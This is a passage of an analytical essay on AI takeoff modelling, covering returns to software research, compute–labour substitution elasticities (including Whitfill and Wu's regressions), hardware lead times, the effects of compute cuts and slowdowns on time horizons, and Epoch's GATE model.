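Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple every year, which gives a return to research (r) of 1. This is close to Tadepalli's 1.07, but the agreement is weak confirmation because both calculations use the same language model study and similar staff counts.

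They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of AI capability. They estimate that its response to algorithmic efficiency is about 6.5, so doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points. For progress to accelerate, those 4.5 points would have to double research effort, which is a continuous rate of about 15% more effort per point.

The hardest part is determining whether a point is worth that much. Cunningham and colleagues say they have "almost no evidence" for this elasticity. Studies of AI's effect on productivity don't show how much one additional point of capability contributes.

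They make a rough calculation from Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. In a later survey, published with Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. Multiplying the three terms gives about 0.56, well below the threshold of 1. Reaching the threshold would have required research effort to rise nearly 12-fold over the same 16 points.

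Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high. Engineering is also only part of research, so the effect on total research effort would be even smaller. But 9% is an average over a period when AI was becoming more useful. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last nine points, the response over those points would have been about at the threshold. The calculation is therefore better evidence that progress was not accelerating throughout the period than that it isn't accelerating now.

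The paper also suggests estimating the missing elasticity from companies' spending. Under its assumptions, the elasticity equals the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers, multiplied by a factor of 0.15 to 0.3 that represents the value of greater capability relative to running more copies. With a factor of 0.3, about half of all research spending would have to go on running AI researchers to reach the threshold, and with a factor of 0.15 the threshold could not be reached. Companies don't publish this share, but OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

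This main condition includes how better algorithms make AI more capable, but not how they reduce the compute needed to run it. In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues add a second loop in which better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers. This loop is similar to Tadepalli's efficiency margin, and it could push progress over the threshold even if the main loop is too weak.

Evidence suggests that this loop is weak for now. METR had AI agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars. People's gains were much steadier, costing an estimated $2,500 for each 1% improvement in speed. The agents' result comes from a single run on one task.

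These findings are compatible with explosions in 49% of Tadepalli's draws, because progress can be below the threshold now and still accelerate later. Even a large gain in efficiency adds little to research output as long as AI can do only some research tasks. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, also judge that the gains from automation haven't reached the threshold, but that newer systems are probably approaching it. They recommend that governments consider requiring AI companies to report how they divide research spending among people, experiments and running AI researchers.

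## How much does it matter whether inputs can replace one another?

Most takeoff models combine their inputs with the same equation, the constant-elasticity production function. For two inputs K and L, output is

Y = (αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = 1 − 1/σ

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution and α is the weight on K. When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so the L term shrinks towards zero as L grows. If both inputs start at 1 and K stays there, output can't rise above

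ceiling = (1/α)^(σ/(1 − σ))

With equal weights, the ceiling is 2 at an elasticity of 0.5, 4 at 0.67 and 32 at 0.83. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note by Davidson, applies the equation to software research. K is the compute available for experiments, L is AI research labour and Y is the pace of software progress. The ceiling is then the largest speed-up possible on today's chips, however many AI researchers there are.

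The table shows how output approaches the ceiling as L grows, with equal weights:

| Growth in L | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.67 | σ = 0.83 | σ = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 times | 1.8 | 2.3 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 100 times | 2.0 | 3.3 | 6.0 | 10 |
| 1,000 times | 2.0 | 3.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 100,000 times | 2.0 | 4.0 | 20 | 316 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 4 | 32 | no ceiling |

The elasticity has little effect on the first tenfold increase but a very large effect later. The inputs' weights also matter, especially when the elasticity is high. At an elasticity of 0.83, the ceiling is 243 if the fixed input has a weight of one-third, but only 7.6 if its weight is two-thirds.

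At an elasticity of two-thirds, the limit is four here, where the stock of chips or machines is fixed. It is eight in the half-automated laboratory described earlier, because people there can move to the remaining tasks.

The *Takeoff speeds report* has a similar ceiling for the whole economy. If physical capital and technology stay fixed, unlimited cognitive labour raises GDP only about fourfold. Davidson gives capital half the weight in GDP, so a fourfold ceiling corresponds to an elasticity of about two-thirds. Increasing the number of AGIs from 100 billion to a trillion might then raise GDP by much less than a factor of two. Growth still continues in the simulation because higher output pays for more capital, which raises the ceiling.

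### Three different elasticities

The elasticity between tasks measures how well extra work of one kind, such as coding, can make up for a shortage of another, such as choosing what to test. This bottleneck disappears as AI learns to do the remaining tasks. At an elasticity of two-thirds, unlimited AI labour can only about double research output when AI can do 20% of the tasks, but can raise it a thousandfold when AI can do 90%. A low elasticity therefore slows the early part of takeoff much more than the end. Davidson estimated that AI starts to contribute more to software research than rising human investment does at about 25% automation, then raised this to about 35% to allow for bottlenecks.

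The elasticity between labour and physical capital measures how far extra workers can make up for missing machines and buildings. Investment removes a shortage of capital over several years, but more capable AI doesn't do so directly. In Davidson's 2023 model, capital does 50% of the tasks in producing goods and services, 30% in hardware research and none in software research.

The elasticity of substitution between research labour and experimental compute measures how easily more or better thinking can replace experiments. In a software intelligence explosion, the stock of chips is fixed, so investment can't relieve a compute bottleneck.

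Economists have mostly measured the elasticity between labour and capital. Forethought gives a range of estimates equivalent to 0.45 to 0.87. Modellers then borrow these figures for the other two relationships. According to Tadepalli, nobody has estimated the elasticity between AI and human labour across research tasks, and the values of 0.5 to 0.67 in existing growth models come from studies of labour and capital. For research labour and experimental compute, there is one direct attempt, by Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*

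| Analysis | Elasticity between | Values | Effect on the result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full Takeoff Model | tasks | central value 0.67 | sixth of the seven leading inputs for takeoff speed |
| Tadepalli | research tasks | 0 to 0.83 | 2% of the variance in whether an explosion occurs |
| Davidson and Houlden | research labour and experimental compute | fixed at 1 | unmeasured, because it never varies |
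| Forethought | research labour and experimental compute | 0.83 to 1 | maximum speed-up rises from 32-fold to unlimited |
| Whitfill and Wu | research labour and experimental compute | below, at or above 1 | changes the condition for an explosion |

### Why an elasticity of 1 is the dividing line

Whitfill and Wu start from an AI that can fully replace human researchers and hold everything except algorithms fixed. With r = λ/β as before, their conditions for explosive growth are:

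| Elasticity between research labour and compute | Condition |
| --- | --- |
| Above 1 | r > 1 |
| Exactly 1 | r × labour's share of research > 1 |
| Below 1 | ideas get easier to find (β < 0) |

The last condition is very hard to meet. If the elasticity is below 1, research effort eventually stops growing, so progress can accelerate only if each improvement takes less effort than the one before. In that case, human researchers alone could also produce an explosion. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible.

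If the elasticity of substitution is exactly 1, a fixed input imposes no ceiling, but it still weakens the feedback loop in proportion to its share. Ho and Whitfill put compute's share of software research at about two-thirds. That divides the returns to labour by three, so r would have to exceed 3 for progress to accelerate, and they find that the adjusted returns are below 1. Davidson and Houlden also assume an elasticity of 1, but they lowered r only from 4 to 3 to account for experimental compute not growing. Much of the disagreement therefore remains even when both sides assume the same elasticity.

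The sharp boundary at 1 also exaggerates the practical difference between nearby values. In the equations, an elasticity of 0.95 rules out an explosion that continues for ever, but with equal weights, progress could still speed up by a factor of about 500,000 before reaching the ceiling. The software would probably run into other limits first.

### What AI companies' spending shows

Whitfill and Wu estimate the elasticity from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their research budgets between 2014 and 2024. If a company minimises its costs,

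ln(research compute ÷ staff) = σ × ln(pay ÷ price of compute) + constant

Suppose pay doubles relative to the price of compute. At an elasticity of substitution of 1, a company doubles its compute per person, and the share of spending on each input doesn't change. At 0.5, it increases compute per person by only 41%. A larger response means compute can more easily replace people. The regression uses 27 observations, each for one company in one year, and gives each company its own constant to allow for lasting differences in productivity.

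The baseline estimate of the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies increased compute per person so much that its share of spending rose. On this evidence, compute and labour are strong substitutes.

But if researchers have to test ideas at nearly the scale of the largest models, each experiment needs more compute as those models grow, so cheaper compute doesn't necessarily make experiments cheaper. Whitfill and Wu therefore estimate a second version in which the input is the number of frontier-scale experiments, or research compute divided by training compute. The elasticity falls to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. Elasticity can't be negative in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers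 are useless without extra experiments.

Whether the estimate is above or below 1 depends on what counts as an experiment. Random error doesn't explain the difference between the two estimates. When Whitfill and Wu allow for errors in the underlying data, the standard errors rise to 0.66 and 0.42, but each estimate is still more than two standard errors from 1.

They repeated both regressions with different samples and methods. Standard errors are in brackets:

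| Version | Total research compute | Frontier-scale experiments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main estimate | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Compute prices adjusted | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |
| Using local wages to isolate changes in pay | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

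Adjusting compute prices changes the results qualitatively, although Whitfill and Wu describe the robustness checks as qualitatively similar to the main results. The adjustment reduces the first estimate to 0.89, which makes compute and labour complements. The bottleneck would be mild, with a ceiling of around 300-fold at equal weights, but their conditions for an explosion are different when the estimate is below 1. The estimate from 2020 onwards is above 1 but too imprecise to rule out values below it.

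The weakest data are for research compute. Whitfill and Wu assume that it was always one-third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption makes the number of frontier-scale experiments constant, although that number is the input whose effect they want to measure. Training compute also appears on both sides of the second regression, which helps explain why the regression accounts for 98% of the variation. Apart from this overlap, the regression mainly has to explain how staff numbers changed. If the actual ratio of research to training compute changed over the decade, the second estimate could be badly wrong.

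The staff counts also include people who don't do research, and many of the pay figures come from job advertisements and salary websites. Whitfill and Wu argue that if the first version were correct, controlling for training compute shouldn't change its result. This casts doubt on the estimate of 2.58 but doesn't strongly support −0.10, because they used the same training figures to construct research compute.

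### The argument that compute would stop an explosion

Sceptics of a fast takeoff argue that AI researchers need compute to run experiments. If the stock of chips is fixed, adding more AI researchers can improve the experiments and reduce the number wasted, but only up to a point. Ideas keep getting harder to find, so once research effort stops growing, progress slows.

Epoch AI used an elasticity of substitution of 0.7, taken from Oberfield and Raval's 2014 estimate for labour and capital in US manufacturing. It concluded that a software explosion would stall before efficiency improved tenfold. Forethought calculates that this elasticity limits the speed-up to about sixfold (fivefold without rounding), but doesn't explain where Epoch's tenfold limit comes from.

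The production function gives a plausible reconstruction. Progress accelerates only while r multiplied by labour's current share of research exceeds 1. That share falls as AI labour becomes abundant. If the two inputs start with equal weights and r is above 2, acceleration ends when AI labour has grown by a factor of

(r − 1)^(σ/(1 − σ))

Here, r measures the returns to all research effort, including compute, before any reduction for labour's share. With an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.7 and an r of 3, acceleration lasts until AI labour has grown 5-fold. This limit stays below 10-fold unless r exceeds about 3.7, and there is no acceleration if r is 2 or less. For most published values of r, Epoch's conclusion therefore follows from its elasticity. With an elasticity of 0.83 and an r of 3, acceleration would last until AI labour had grown 32-fold.

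A ceiling would also limit the initial jump in speed when AI takes over research. With equal weights, an elasticity of two-thirds would cap that jump at fourfold, but three-quarters of Davidson and Houlden's draws are higher than that. The initial speed-up was one of the two most influential inputs in their model, so fixing the elasticity at 1 leaves out an important source of uncertainty.

### How well Davidson's reply holds up

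Davidson first objects to the borrowed elasticity estimate. Elasticities are hard to measure, and the ratio of labour to capital in the data typically varies by only about a factor of two, whereas an explosion would increase AI labour by several orders of magnitude. These objections undermine the claim that the ceiling is as low as five or six, but they don't show that it is higher, because substitution could also get harder outside the observed range.

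He also argues that elasticities are higher in the long run. The economist Charles Jones suggested that firms eventually invent ways of working that suit a new balance of inputs, which brings the elasticity close to 1. Fast-thinking AI might make this adjustment in days or weeks instead of decades. That is possible if the adjustment mainly takes thought, but finding new research methods may require experiments. If the elasticity did reach 1, the ceiling would disappear, but compute's share would still reduce the returns.

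As an extreme case, Davidson imagines unlimited AIs doing the arithmetic of an experiment in their heads, so that labour replaces compute completely. He accepts that this isn't feasible. It also wouldn't help if the number of chips were fixed, because the AIs themselves run on chips and would use far more computation simulating the experiment than running it directly would take.

More capable researchers could help in ways that a larger number of ordinary ones would not. Forethought cites a survey of eight AI researchers whose median guess was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher at a company were as good as its best. That exceeds the fivefold ceiling at an elasticity of 0.7, even though no researcher in the example is better than the best human. The survey is small and collects guesses, but it addresses a gap in the evidence, because the manufacturing studies measure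 the effect of adding workers, and Whitfill and Wu treat all researchers as equally good.

Another objection is that the number of experiments isn't fixed. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability, as well as twice as many AI researchers. If both inputs double, research effort doubles whatever the elasticity is, and the condition for an explosion goes back to r > 1. This would remove the bottleneck entirely only if better algorithms reduce the compute needed per experiment at the same rate as the compute needed per AI researcher.

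The sceptic can answer that useful experiments must be nearly as large as the largest training runs. Better algorithms make those runs more capable, not smaller, so the number of frontier-scale experiments stays the same. Davidson replies that this number has fallen over the past ten years, because the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, yet algorithms have kept improving. This is good evidence against the extreme view that progress depends entirely on frontier-scale experiments. It doesn't show how much these experiments matter, because companies also hired many more researchers over the same period.

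AI might also get better at predicting large-scale results from small experiments. In the second version of Whitfill and Wu's model, this ability doesn't affect the condition for an explosion if it stays fixed. If it kept improving, the same chips could run more useful experiments.

Davidson adds that there are several routes to better AI, including small experiments, new software built around existing models, and models that help produce their own training data. An explosion needs only one route that doesn't depend heavily on compute. But that route also has to improve AI far enough, and he doesn't estimate how far any of them could improve it.

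His preferred range for the elasticity, 0.83 to 1, comes mostly from his judgement about the maximum speed-up, so it isn't separate evidence for that judgement. After thinking through what abundant AI researchers could do and talking to people in the field, he considers a maximum below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible. He then works backwards to the elasticity, and the result depends on his assumption that the inputs have equal weight. A 30-fold maximum corresponds to an elasticity of 0.83 if compute has half the weight, but 0.76 if it has one-third and 0.89 if it has two-thirds.

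Forethought also concludes that the choice between 0.83 and 1 makes little difference until AI labour has grown by about five orders of magnitude. But in the table of outputs, a thousandfold increase makes progress 10 times faster at 0.83 and 32 times faster at 1. In Davidson and Houlden's simulation, research labour has already grown about 900-fold on the first day. The early stages could still be fast at either value, though faster at 1.

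Overall, Davidson estimates a 10–40% chance that AI companies could increase effective training compute by at least five orders of magnitude in under a year without more hardware. He calls the numbers very tentative. They are lower than his arguments might suggest because he still thinks a hard bottleneck is plausible, especially later in an explosion.

### Why the elasticity accounts for so little variance in Tadepalli's model

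Raising the elasticity of substitution in Tadepalli's model from 0 to 0.83 multiplies capability returns by almost six but has no effect on efficiency returns. Capability returns are the tighter constraint in only a fifth of draws, and in most draws they are high enough for an explosion anyway.

If the elasticity were 1 or more, capability could never prevent an explosion, and the outcome would depend on efficiency returns alone. The share of draws with an explosion would then rise from 49% to 56%. Complete certainty that AI can easily replace people across tasks would therefore raise that share by only seven percentage points, the largest effect possible. This small effect explains the index of 0.02, but it applies only to the elasticity between research tasks.

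Adding experimental compute would make a much bigger difference. If the compute stock were fixed and the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labour were below 1, research effort would have a permanent ceiling. Because Tadepalli assumes that ideas get harder to find, no draw would then produce an explosion. Even at an elasticity of 1, an explosion would require efficiency returns above 3 if compute's share were two-thirds. By a rough calculation from the input distributions, about 1% of draws reach that level.

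The ranking of inputs would also change. Suppose there is a 50% chance that experimental compute prevents an explosion whatever the other inputs are, and that otherwise it has no effect. Explosions would then occur in about 25% of draws. Learning whether this bottleneck exists would remove 32% of the variance in the outcome, and learning the rate of efficiency progress would remove 15%, down from 45%.

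## What do delays in hardware scaling change?

The arguments about software intelligence explosions assume a fixed number of chips. In practice, the number keeps growing during takeoff, and AI may speed up that growth. How much this matters depends on how quickly new computing power arrives compared with how quickly software improves.

### How hardware enters the Full Takeoff Model

The physical computation used in the largest training run can grow in three ways. Factories can make more chips, chips can deliver more computation per dollar, or one developer can take a larger share of existing chips. Taking a larger share is the quickest way until the share reaches its maximum.

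The number of chips depends on investment, and Davidson expects it to grow at about 22% a year once investors recognize AI's potential. Chip quality, measured in FLOP per dollar, depends on hardware research. His central estimate for the returns to hardware research is about 5, four times the central value for software. This means that when cumulative research doubles, FLOP per dollar doubles five times, or grows 32-fold. If cumulative research grows at 5% a year, FLOP per dollar grows at 25%.

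The hardware adoption delay, a separate input, is the time between designing a chip and selling it. Its central value is one year, with a range from zero to 2.5 years. Zero applies to designs that existing production lines can make straight away, and 2.5 years is roughly the time needed to build a new chip factory. After the delay, factories still need months or years to make enough of the new chips to affect the world's total.

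Chips also limit how many AIs can run. The *Takeoff speeds report* estimates that renting enough computation to match a human brain already cost about $10 an hour, so chips usually constrain running AIs less than training them. The limit on running AIs can matter if AGI takes little compute to train, because developers could then train it before there are enough chips to run many copies. In most simulations, the world can run ten billion AGIs less than two years after training the first.

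### Why better chips help slowly

Returns of 5 look more than sufficient for an explosion driven by hardware. Suppose AI does all the hardware research, its algorithms stay the same, and spending on chips is constant. When FLOP per dollar doubles, the same spending can eventually run twice as many AI researchers. Progress then accelerates if the returns, multiplied by the parallelisation penalty λ, exceed 1. With returns of 5, this holds unless λ is below 0.2. (A shortage of physical equipment could still hold progress back until investment relieves it.)

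A better chip design takes years to raise total computation much, because it only improves newly made chips. Suppose the world has 100 chips and makes 30 more each year, and someone designs a chip that is twice as fast. Production switches to the new design after a year. Three years after that, the world has 130 old chips and 90 new ones, which together do the work of 310 old chips. Without the new design, it would have had 220 old chips. Four years after the discovery, the new design has therefore raised total computation by only 41%. An algorithm that is twice as efficient can run on all the existing chips almost immediately.

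A fixed delay also leaves a wider gap between the newest designs and the chips on sale as research speeds up. When FLOP per dollar doubles every 2.5 years, a one-year delay means the newest designs offer about 32% more FLOP per dollar than the chips on sale. In Davidson's simulations, the median doubling time falls to 0.3 years just before full automation, and at that rate a one-year delay means they offer ten times as much.

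Davidson's seven leading inputs include neither the adoption delay nor the returns to hardware research, and his summary gives no separate result for changing either. A rough breakdown of the central case suggests this is because cheaper compute adds little to growth in effective compute. While AI crosses the gap, effective compute grows by about 1.3 orders of magnitude a year, of which better algorithms contribute 0.8, higher spending 0.3 and cheaper compute 0.2. If FLOP per dollar stopped improving, crossing a gap of 3.5 orders of magnitude would take 3.2 years instead of 2.7.

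This somewhat understates the effect, because worse chips also mean fewer AI researchers and slower software progress. But hardware matters much more before AI speeds up research. In the earlier calculation without AI's contribution, more and better chips accounted for 47 of the 78 percentage points of growth once the largest run's share had peaked. Without those 47 points, crossing two orders of magnitude would take 14.9 years instead of 5.9.

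### How long the delays could be

Davidson's one-year delay covers only the step from design to sale. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025) estimates the whole period between planning a project and deploying the resulting AI model, depending on how much a company invests in compute:

| Main constraint | Investment in compute | Lead time in years |
| --- | --- | --- |
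| Renting chips | under $30 million | about 0 |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 0.5 |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 |
| Upgrading a fab | $30 billion | 2 |
| Building a leading-edge fab | $300 billion | 4–5 |

The last row suggests that Davidson's slowest value is too optimistic for very large investments. Fabs built in the United States between 2010 and 2020 took about 2.5 years to construct, which matches his figure, but permits and preparation can add several more years. But xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, when one or two years would have been typical. Lead times therefore depend partly on how much a company will pay to shorten them.

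Epoch AI concludes that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to lead times. In 2025, OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute, and at its growth rate of 2.2-fold a year, it would have reached a trillion dollars around 2030. Longer lead times move that date to about 2035. But a trillion dollars is less than two tenfold increases from $15 billion, so adding a year for each explains only about two of the roughly five years of delay. Epoch says the delays accumulate but doesn't give the formula. Elsewhere, the same article refers to eight months per tenfold increase instead of a year, so the 2035 date is best treated as an illustration.

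The argument also depends on investors waiting for the results of one project before they pay for a much larger one. If they order several generations of data centres in advance, long lead times delay each generation but don't necessarily slow the growth from one to the next. Epoch's argument is strongest when the next project costs hundreds of billions of dollars and nobody knows whether it will pay off.

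### When slower growth in compute matters

Slower growth matters most when software can't accelerate on its own, which happens when r, the returns to software research, is below 1. Suppose AI does all the software research and its output is proportional to the number of chips. If r is below 1, software growth settles at

growth in software = r ÷ (1 − r) × growth in compute

When r is 0.5, software grows at the same rate as compute, and when r is 0.8, it grows four times as fast. In both cases, halving compute growth eventually halves software growth. If r is above 1, software growth keeps accelerating even when compute doesn't grow.

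The same assumptions give the time a software improvement takes. If it would take u years on a fixed stock of chips, and compute instead grows at a continuous rate g, it takes

ln(1 + g × u) ÷ g years

The table applies this to ten doublings of software efficiency, with no parallelisation penalty. The first doubling would take three months on fixed chips. The full growth rate of 47% a year combines Davidson's 22% for the number of chips with 25% for their quality.

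| r | Compute fixed | Growth of 23.5% a year | Growth of 47% a year | Growth of 47%, starting a year late |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 256 years | 17.5 | 10.2 | 11.2 |
| 0.8 | 6.2 | 3.8 | 2.9 | 3.6 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| 1.25 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

Halving the growth in compute adds more than seven years at an r of 0.5 but only about three weeks at an r of 2. At an r of 2, software improves so fast that the explosion is nearly over before much new hardware arrives. A one-year delay in hardware scaling adds almost the full year at an r of 0.5 but only about seven weeks at an r of 2.

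How useful it is to know the hardware delay depends on r, an interaction that one-at-a-time analysis could easily miss. Varying the delay with r fixed at 1.25 makes the delay look unimportant, but it might be among the most important inputs if r is 0.5. Davidson and Houlden's range for r, 0.4 to 3.6, includes both values.

### Automating hardware research as well

In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model an economy in which research in one sector makes research in other sectors more productive. For example, better chips let AI do more software research, and better software lets AI do more chip research. Higher output also pays for more research. In the model, growth accelerates without limit if these technological and economic feedback loops are together strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

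A version with only software and hardware shows how the threshold moves. Suppose AI does all the software research and a share f of the hardware research, and that an elasticity of 1 between human and AI work lets us use f as AI's weight. Acceleration then requires

r + f × (returns to hardware research) > 1

With hardware returns of 5, even a small f makes a large difference. The last column uses Davidson and Houlden's distribution for r.

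| Share of hardware research automated | r needed for acceleration | Draws of r above that value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 1 | 58% |
| 5% | 0.75 | 71% |
| 10% | 0.5 | 90% |
| 20% | 0 | 100% |

In this simple version, if AI automates a fifth of hardware research, software returns no longer affect whether progress accelerates. An elasticity below 1 would weaken the hardware loop, because the people doing the other four-fifths of the research would limit output.

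In a simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues find that automating all software research and 5% of research in other sectors leads within six years to a singularity, meaning that growth becomes infinite in the equations. They also find that bottlenecks don't prevent this if AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough. This is more optimistic than the permanent ceiling from a fixed stock of chips, because here the stock can grow and fewer and fewer tasks require people.

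The time it takes to make and install chips doesn't change the threshold. If hardware research is growing at a steady rate, its results grow at the same rate a year later. But the delay does determine how quickly progress accelerates when software can't do it alone. Roughly, the growth rate of AI's research effort is multiplied by

f × (returns to hardware research) ÷ (1 − r)

over each period as long as the delay. With r at 0.8, f at 5% and hardware returns of 5, that factor is 1.25. If chips take one year to go from research to installation, the growth rate doubles about every three years. If they take 2.5 years, it doubles about every eight. Both cases eventually lead to explosive growth in the equations, but the second gives people much longer to notice and respond. Above an r of 1, software sets the pace and the formula no longer applies.

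### What a tenfold cut in compute would do

Slower growth in compute is different from losing existing compute. A company that loses 90% of its chips must run fewer AI researchers and experiments from the first day, however high r is.

The LessWrong post *how slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute* estimates that cutting an AGI company's research compute tenfold would make takeoff about six times slower, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. The cut applies equally to experiments, automated researchers and final training runs. Both scenarios assume that compute and labour stop growing when the first milestone is reached, so the estimate separates the effect of having less compute from the effect of slower compute growth.

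The result depends on the Full Takeoff Model's unusual treatment of training, which multiplies physical compute by current software efficiency. If we represent the cut as a tenfold reduction in accumulated training compute, AI instantly gets worse. This overestimates the slowdown, because the company still has its best model. If we leave the accumulated compute alone, each new algorithm improves the results of all the training the company has ever done. This underestimates the slowdown, because the company can only train with the new algorithm on the chips it has left.

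The post instead multiplies each year's training computation by that year's software efficiency and adds the result to what the AI has already learned. AI progress falls tenfold at first, then partly recovers as better software makes the remaining training more productive. Once it has settled, the slowdown is

(D × 10^β)^(1/(1 + β))

D is the factor by which the cut directly reduces research effort, and β measures how quickly further software improvements get harder to find. If D already includes any duplication among researchers, β is 1/r. If the cut reduces research effort by a factor of 3.2, the slowdown is 6.8-fold at an r of 0.5 and 4.6-fold at an r of 2. High software returns reduce the slowdown, but far less than in the table of growth rates.

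The formula's steady state is an approximation, so the post also tests the cut in a modified version of the AI Futures Model, a later takeoff simulation. At the median settings, the slowdown ranges from 5.2 to about 6, depending on when the cut happens. Most of the uncertainty comes from the current rate of software progress, followed by how much research depends on experimental compute, which the modellers estimated by asking AI researchers. The model treats training as one continuous run. A real company sometimes has to train from scratch, which would make the slowdown from the cut larger.

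Stopping compute growth early can also cause long delays if research needs many experiments. In a run of the AI Futures Model with Kokotajlo's settings, AI that can do all of a leading company's coding arrives in 2030. If compute for experiments and training stops growing at the start of 2027, that AI arrives in 2039, so progress that would have taken three years takes twelve. The time from that milestone to superintelligence rises from 1.33 years to well over five.

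### Slower compute growth and time horizons

If only experiments limit research, slower compute growth matters at any value of r. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, make this assumption and apply it to METR's time horizons.

In their model, a time horizon depends on effective training compute, and algorithms improve only through computation spent on experiments. If training and experimental compute grow together, then

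growth in time horizon = e × (1 + r) × growth in compute

Here e is the percentage increase in the time horizon from 1% more training compute with the same algorithms. Time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, while compute also grew at a roughly constant rate. Whitfill and colleagues infer from these trends that e × (1 + r) is constant, so halving the growth rate of compute would halve the growth rate of time horizons.

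The historical trends alone can't show that compute caused the improvement, since two quantities can grow steadily for separate reasons. To test this, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, because models in the same family use nearly the same algorithms. On logarithmic scales, one common slope explains 91% of the variation within groups across 30 data points, and 95% after adjusting for how efficiently each model used its training compute.

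This supports a constant e over about four orders of magnitude, but the evidence is thin because it covers only two model families and many of the time horizons are estimated from other benchmarks. The gains also level off somewhat for the largest models. More importantly, comparing models with the same algorithms doesn't test whether algorithmic progress depends on compute, which is the assumption that makes the slowdown's effect so large.

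For the forecast, they used OpenAI's own projections of its compute spending to 2030, which *The Information* reported in September 2025. They assumed that growth then continues at the 2029–2030 rate and that FLOP per dollar improves as it did from 2018 to 2025. Compute stays close to its earlier trend until about 2028 and then slows. The resulting delays are:

| Milestone | Delay compared with the past trend |
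| --- | --- |
| One-week tasks, 50% success | about 2 years |
| One-month tasks, 50% success | about 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One-month tasks, 80% success | 7 years |

Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown begins. The delays shrink if time horizons grow faster than the seven-month trend before 2028, because AI then passes more of these milestones while compute is still growing quickly.

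If human researchers also contribute to algorithms and their numbers keep growing, halving the growth in compute reduces the growth in time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%. This calculation gives labour about two-thirds of the weight in research, and giving compute more weight would bring the reduction closer to 50%.

The other check allows e to fall as training runs grow, which fits the levelling-off among the largest models. The delay for one-week tasks then rises from about two years to seven. A small change in the curve's shape therefore affects the delay far more than adding human researchers does, and data from the available models are barely enough to tell the two shapes apart.

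Whitfill and colleagues state that their assumption rules out a software-only singularity. Their forecast applies only while experimental compute is the main limit on research, or until AI labour can make up for the shortage of compute. If r is well above 1 and AI researchers need little extra compute, much of the slowdown after 2028 could come too late to matter.

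## What drives the results of GATE and the AI Futures Model?

Whitfill and colleagues took future spending on compute from OpenAI's projections, whereas Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) calculates it using a model of the whole economy. The model has three parts. The first converts investment in chips and research into effective compute. The second converts effective compute into the share of tasks that AI can do and the number of "digital workers" available to do them. The third calculates world output from human workers, digital workers and capital, and part of that output pays for the next round of investment. An imaginary planner chooses how much to invest, and in what, to maximize the value people get from consumption over time.

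GATE's outputs include economic growth, investment in chips and research, the size of the largest training run and the share of tasks that AI can do. With the default inputs, GATE reaches AGI in 2034, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*. GATE's equations measure research input in dollars. AI speeds up research by making the economy richer and investment more worthwhile, not by doing the research itself. GATE does not split AI research into tasks that AI gradually takes over, although the same post groups it with the Full Takeoff Model as if it did.

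### Wide ranges but no ranking

Epoch gives a default and a range for each of GATE's main inputs. It doesn't rank them, run a Monte Carlo analysis or report how many years any input adds. These are some of the ranges:

| Input | Default | Range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AGI training requirement, in FLOP | 10^36.5 | 10^33–10^41 |
| FLOP gap, as a fraction of the distance from the largest training run to AGI | 0.55 | 0.4–0.8 |
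| Share of tasks AI can do at the start of 2025 | 10% | 5–20% |
| Largest possible improvement in software | 10,000-fold | 50-fold to 100 million-fold |
| Elasticity of substitution between tasks | 0.61 | 0.17–0.83 |
| Exponent on the cost of adding chips quickly | 4 | 3–5 |
| Time needed to add chips without large extra costs | 2 years | 1–4 years |
| Largest increase in computation for running AI | 10^5 | 10^3–10^7 |
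| Orders of magnitude of running computation that replace one of training | 2 | 1–4 |

Users can change these values in an online version of the model or choose a preset. One preset sets the inputs to their 95th-percentile estimates. That combination is possible but unlikely, like the corners of the earlier two-input example.

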